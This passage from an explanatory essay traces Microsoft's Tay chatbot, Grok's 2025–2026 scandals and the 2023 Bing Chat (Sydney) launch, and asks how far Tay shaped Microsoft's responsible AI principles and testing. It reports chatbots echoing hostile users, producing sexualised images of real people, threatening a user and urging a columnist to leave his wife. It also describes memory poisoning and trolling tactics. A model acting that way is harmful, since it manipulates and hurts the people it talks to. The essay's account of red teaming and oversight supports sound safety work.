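- What would trolling look like for this product, and how would the team detect it?
- Could an attacker embarrass the company by forcing the product to carry out specific actions?

The last question covers the repeat command, which a review of training data alone would miss. Marshall and colleagues also point out that trolls can exploit a filter by using certain words so that the system bans innocent people whose names match those words.

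Smith and Browne could therefore have been much more specific about "stronger AI safeguards", since their own company had written down many of them. Microsoft has since made adversarial testing routine. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its testers describe attacking more than 100 of the company's products. They test whole products, not only the models inside them, which would matter in a case like Tay's because the repeat command was probably a hand-written rule rather than something the model had learned.

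### Grok in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, nine years after Tay, Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar failure with Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on X, formerly Twitter. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model. The change had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's whole run. It had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

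Several of Tay's problems recurred with Grok, which took its cue from hostile users and posted in public at once, with nothing reliable checking its replies first. xAI, like Microsoft, seems not to have tested how its product would behave among the people most likely to abuse it. But Grok hadn't learned from those people in the way Tay was supposed to. Companies now usually train a model before release and leave it fixed while people use it, so users' posts affect a reply only because the software includes them in the text the model reads. The source of the trouble also differed, because xAI had itself told Grok to be provocative, whereas nobody at Microsoft had asked for anything like what Tay wrote. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault, and the company could fix the problem by removing those instructions.

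Many assistants can still be poisoned even if the underlying model doesn't change as people use it, because they now keep a memory of past conversations. Microsoft has found 31 companies using hidden instructions to plant favourable remarks about themselves in that memory.

The Grok scandal of January 2026 had even less to do with learning. Users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, asking Grok to show them in bikinis or with their clothes removed. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. This resembles "repeat after me" more than poisoning, because the system did what people asked. The harm was worse than most of what Tay did, since each image humiliated a real person. A list of banned words would have done little to stop a request as plain as "put her in a bikini". xAI had to make Grok refuse such edits, or check the finished images before anyone saw them.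 It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make the pictures. Some days later it announced that it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

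## Did Tay shape Microsoft's AI principles?

Tay probably influenced Microsoft's AI principles, but the best evidence is the word of the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft published its six principles in January 2018, almost two years after Tay, and by then it had many other reasons to worry about AI. Smith helped to write the principles, but in the passages the press quoted from their book, he and Browne don't say that the principles came from Tay.

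### What Nadella said in 2016

Nadella later told USA Today that he had emailed the people who built Tay, telling them to keep pushing and that he was with them. He said he had also asked them to show empathy for anyone Tay had hurt.

In public he was more critical of the chatbot. On 30 March 2016, the day Tay accidentally came back online, he opened Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. He said bots should augment human abilities, be trustworthy, and be inclusive and respectful. "Tay was not up to these marks", he added, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. Devine (2016) reported in *Microsoft talks up 'conversations as a platform' at Build 2016* that Nadella also said social bots in Asia were doing a little better.

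Tay probably did not inspire all three of these principles, because it had failed only a week earlier and a keynote takes longer than that to prepare. The first principle also addresses a different concern. According to NDTV, Nadella had said earlier in March that he wanted to add emotional intelligence to Microsoft's products without suggesting that they could replace human contact.

On 28 June Nadella published a longer list in an essay for the online magazine Slate. ITPro's 2020 article *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* presents the essay as his answer to Tay and as the origin of Microsoft's later policies. The link to later policies is well supported, since Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* says that its 2016 principles "evolved into the six". The link to Tay depends mostly on timing. Boyle's *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI* (2016), published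 when the essay came out, doesn't mention Tay. It connects the essay with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking's warning about autonomous weapons and a series of White House workshops on AI.

The earliest clear link is an interview Nadella gave Quartz in September 2016. He said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI must be "resilient to attacks". He compared what happened to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it stops working, and called it a "corpus attack", meaning data poisoning. Data poisoning was at most part of what went wrong. Nadella also said Tay had made Microsoft think about what quality assurance means for AI, and whether to launch on a public body of text or "in a different corpus first and watch".

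Nadella said in the interview that Microsoft "didn't face the same thing in China", where social conversation is different, so he had already drawn both of Smith and Browne's lessons three years before their book. He also said that Tay had helped the company get "even more grounded in the design principles we talked about". By this account, Tay strengthened existing principles rather than producing them.

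### The 2016 list and the 2018 principles

Smith and Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI and research group, set out the six principles in *The Future Computed*, a short book Microsoft released on 17 January 2018. The table roughly matches them with the six in the Slate essay, which MSPoweruser reproduced almost in full in *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*.

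| Slate essay, June 2016 | *The Future Computed*, January 2018 | Does it address a failure like Tay's? |
|---|---|---|
| Assist humanity | No direct counterpart | Hardly; it concerns human autonomy and dangerous work |
| Be transparent | Transparency | Slightly |
| Be efficient without destroying people's dignity | Inclusiveness | Partly, since Tay insulted whole groups of people |
| Protect privacy intelligently | Privacy and security | Security does, privacy doesn't |
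| Have algorithmic accountability, so that people can undo unintended harm | Accountability | Yes |
| Guard against bias | Fairness | Less than it seems |
| No separate item | Reliability and safety | Yes, most directly |

When Microsoft wrote about fairness in 2018, it mainly had decisions about people in mind. Its example was that a system advising on medical treatment should make the same recommendation to everyone with similar symptoms. This concern did not come from Tay, and a company could satisfy it completely and still release a racist chatbot like Tay. Microsoft has since widened its idea of fairness. In CTech's *Bird's eye view*, an August 2023 interview, Sarah Bird, who led the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI work, said that fairness in generative AI also covers language that stereotypes or demeans a group.

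The principle of reliability and safety fits Tay much better. According to a reprint of Microsoft's text, *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence from Microsoft*, systems should be rigorously tested so that they respond safely to situations nobody anticipated and "do not evolve in ways that are inconsistent with original expectations". The last phrase could almost describe Tay as Microsoft explained it, a chatbot that learned the wrong things from its users. But it would apply equally to any system that keeps learning after release.

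If the Slate essay was a response to Tay, it is odd that it has no separate item for reliability. Nadella came close when he wrote that AI devices must detect new threats and that designers must plan for "the expected and the unexpected". Three months later he talked to Quartz about attacks and quality assurance, and by January 2018 reliability was one of Microsoft's six principles. Microsoft most likely took some time to add the technical lesson of Tay to its principles, though self-driving cars and medical software gave it good reasons to include reliability even without Tay.

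### Who credits Tay?

Nadella made his strongest statement in October 2017, three months before the six principles appeared. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that Tay had "really influenced our design principles", according to Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He added that Microsoft had to foresee such attacks, test its AI and accept responsibility for how it behaved. His testimony deserves a good deal of weight because he was in charge throughout and it agrees with what he had told Quartz a year earlier, although a chief executive has an obvious interest in describing an embarrassment as a lesson.

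Two of his colleagues said much the same in 2023. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for its work on AI safety and ethics in a podcast interview, which Mollman (2023) quoted in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I.* Bird called it "a very important learning experience". CTech wrote that Microsoft set up her department because of Tay, but this is the journalist's claim rather than hers. Neither is as good a witness as Nadella, because Scott came from LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in December 2016, and Bird worked at Facebook for a year and a half between 2017 and 2019. They also spoke when Microsoft was promoting a new chatbot and wanted people to believe that it had learned from Tay.

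The history of Aether, Microsoft's advisory committee on AI and ethics, gives the claim little support. Eric Horvitz's *Aether Committee* says that he and Smith founded it in 2016 and that it helped to develop the principles, but doesn't mention Tay. The committee's first full project also addressed a different kind of problem. In 2017 it proposed a special review for any Microsoft AI product that could cause serious physical or psychological injury, affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. These tests fit products such as facial recognition far better than an entertainment chatbot, which wouldn't obviously have met any of them, although someone could have argued that the abuse Tay posted was an attack on human dignity.

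Smith would be the ideal source, because he co-founded Aether and co-wrote *The Future Computed*. But in the quoted passages about Tay he calls for stronger safeguards without mentioning the principles, and one reader's notes on the AI ethics chapter of his book with Browne list the principles without mentioning Tay. In *Governing AI*, a talk from May 2023, Smith cited that chapter and said Microsoft had been working on responsible AI for six years, which puts the start in 2017, the year after Tay. He didn't credit any particular incident. The claim that Tay shaped the principles therefore rests on Nadella, two later colleagues and journalists, not on Smith and Browne.

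### From principles to rules

Aether could only advise Microsoft, and ITPro criticised it as a "non-binding advisory body" that promoted "fairly vague principles" and could neither make nor enforce policy. Still, Horvitz says its reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others.

The advice closest to Tay's case was also voluntary. In November 2018 Microsoft published guidelines for people who build chatbots. Lili Cheng, the executive who announced them, called them "just that – guidelines". She told developers to think about how people would use a bot, take steps to prevent abuse, and consider Microsoft's software for detecting offensive text. A bot that takes pizza orders, she wrote, should stay away from race, gender, religion and politics. That advice is much harder to apply to a social chatbot, whose users may want to talk about any of those things. Cheng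 credited lessons from Zo and from Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, but not from Tay. Zo was Tay's more cautious replacement, so Tay probably influenced the guidelines through it.

Microsoft responded to the charge of weakness by setting up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 (2018, according to ITPro) to write and oversee rules for the whole company. Natasha Crampton, who has led the office since July 2019, described it to ITPro as the "governance complement" to Aether's advice. The main set of rules is the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the six principles into requirements for engineers. Bird said the 2019 version was "not very actionable" because it required teams to make a system fair without explaining how. Microsoft was still testing it with a few teams in 2020. A more detailed version followed in 2022, six years after Tay.

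Some critics think a company's internal rules can never be strong enough. Semafor cited Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, who argued that it is hopeless to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require. Smith partly agrees. In his 2023 talk, he listed Microsoft's principles, standard, training and audits, then said "that's not enough" and called for laws.

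### Bing Chat in 2023

The first big public test came on 7 February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that executives talked at length at the launch about their many layers of safeguards, and that Smith sat on a panel about responsible AI. In his podcast interview, released three days later, Scott said the principles Microsoft had worked on since Tay were one reason it could adopt OpenAI's technology with so little internal resistance. If he is right, Microsoft's response to Tay helped it adopt the technology faster, as well as making it more careful.

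Within days users were calling the chatbot's replies "unhinged" and "rude". It scolded one tester for not having "been a good user" after he pointed out a mistake. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft blamed long conversations. Mollman's *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023) reported that the executive Jordi Ribas wrote that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and lead to a tone "that we did not intend". Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) quoted the company as saying the risk began at 15 or more questions. Microsoft also said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, according to Bove's *Microsoft thinks its increasingly disturbing A.I. projects can 'solve ... societal problems'* (2023). The company meant this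 to be reassuring, but up to one conversation in ten could still have run long enough to go wrong. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty a day, and later raised the limits.

Smith defended the launch a few weeks later on *60 Minutes*. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, he said that the chatbot "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of the kind of conversation "that we did not anticipate", and that engineers fixed the problem within 24 hours. He didn't think Microsoft had released it too soon. He expected regulation and said he would probably support an agency for digital technology.

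His explanation is much like Peter Lee's in 2016, which also blamed something Microsoft hadn't foreseen. It is less convincing the second time, because Microsoft had by then run social chatbots for almost nine years and knew that some people talk to them for hours. XiaoIce's designers had even limited the length of sessions. Their aim was to prevent addiction rather than hostility, but anyone who knew their work would have thought to test a two-hour conversation.

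Microsoft had received a warning about Sydney itself. It had been testing earlier versions in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user there posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude when he compared it to another robot. When he threatened to report it, Sydney told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resemble what Roose and others saw later. Semafor reported that the customer service representative on the forum didn't seem to understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, first said that testing had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

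A tester had apparently found this problem before the launch, which undermines Scott's remark to Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". In 2016 Nadella had wondered about releasing a chatbot somewhere else first and watching what happened. Microsoft did release Sydney elsewhere first, but neglected to watch what happened there.

Microsoft had learned some of Tay's lesson, though. It released Bing Chat to a limited number of people from a waiting list, and the replies went to one user at a time instead of to everyone on Twitter. Engineers studied users' examples every day and adjusted the system, according to Bird, and Microsoft never had to withdraw Bing Chat. Testing was still the weak point, and Bird herself said the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users".

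### Testing before release today

Microsoft now reviews far more before release. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The company also carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, under a programme that began in Aether. In 2025 its adversarial testers, the red team, ran more than 100 operations, about one and a half times as many as the year before.

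These figures measure how much checking Microsoft does, not how many dangerous faults it finds or misses. They also suggest that the red team never tests most products, since there were roughly 25 reviews for every red-team operation. This may be sensible, because the team concentrates on new and high-impact technology and product groups do their own testing. But in 2016 Tay, a playful chatbot for young adults, would probably not have looked like a high-impact product.

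The report's examples of gradual release are more encouraging. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and arrange meetings, to an early-access programme in March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, opened in May to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft has also rewritten the Responsible AI Standard, adding requirements for software that holds open-ended, personal conversations. Teams must now use techniques to keep such software from acting like a person and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with extra protection for young people. These rules would have covered both Tay and XiaoIce, with its affectionate persona.
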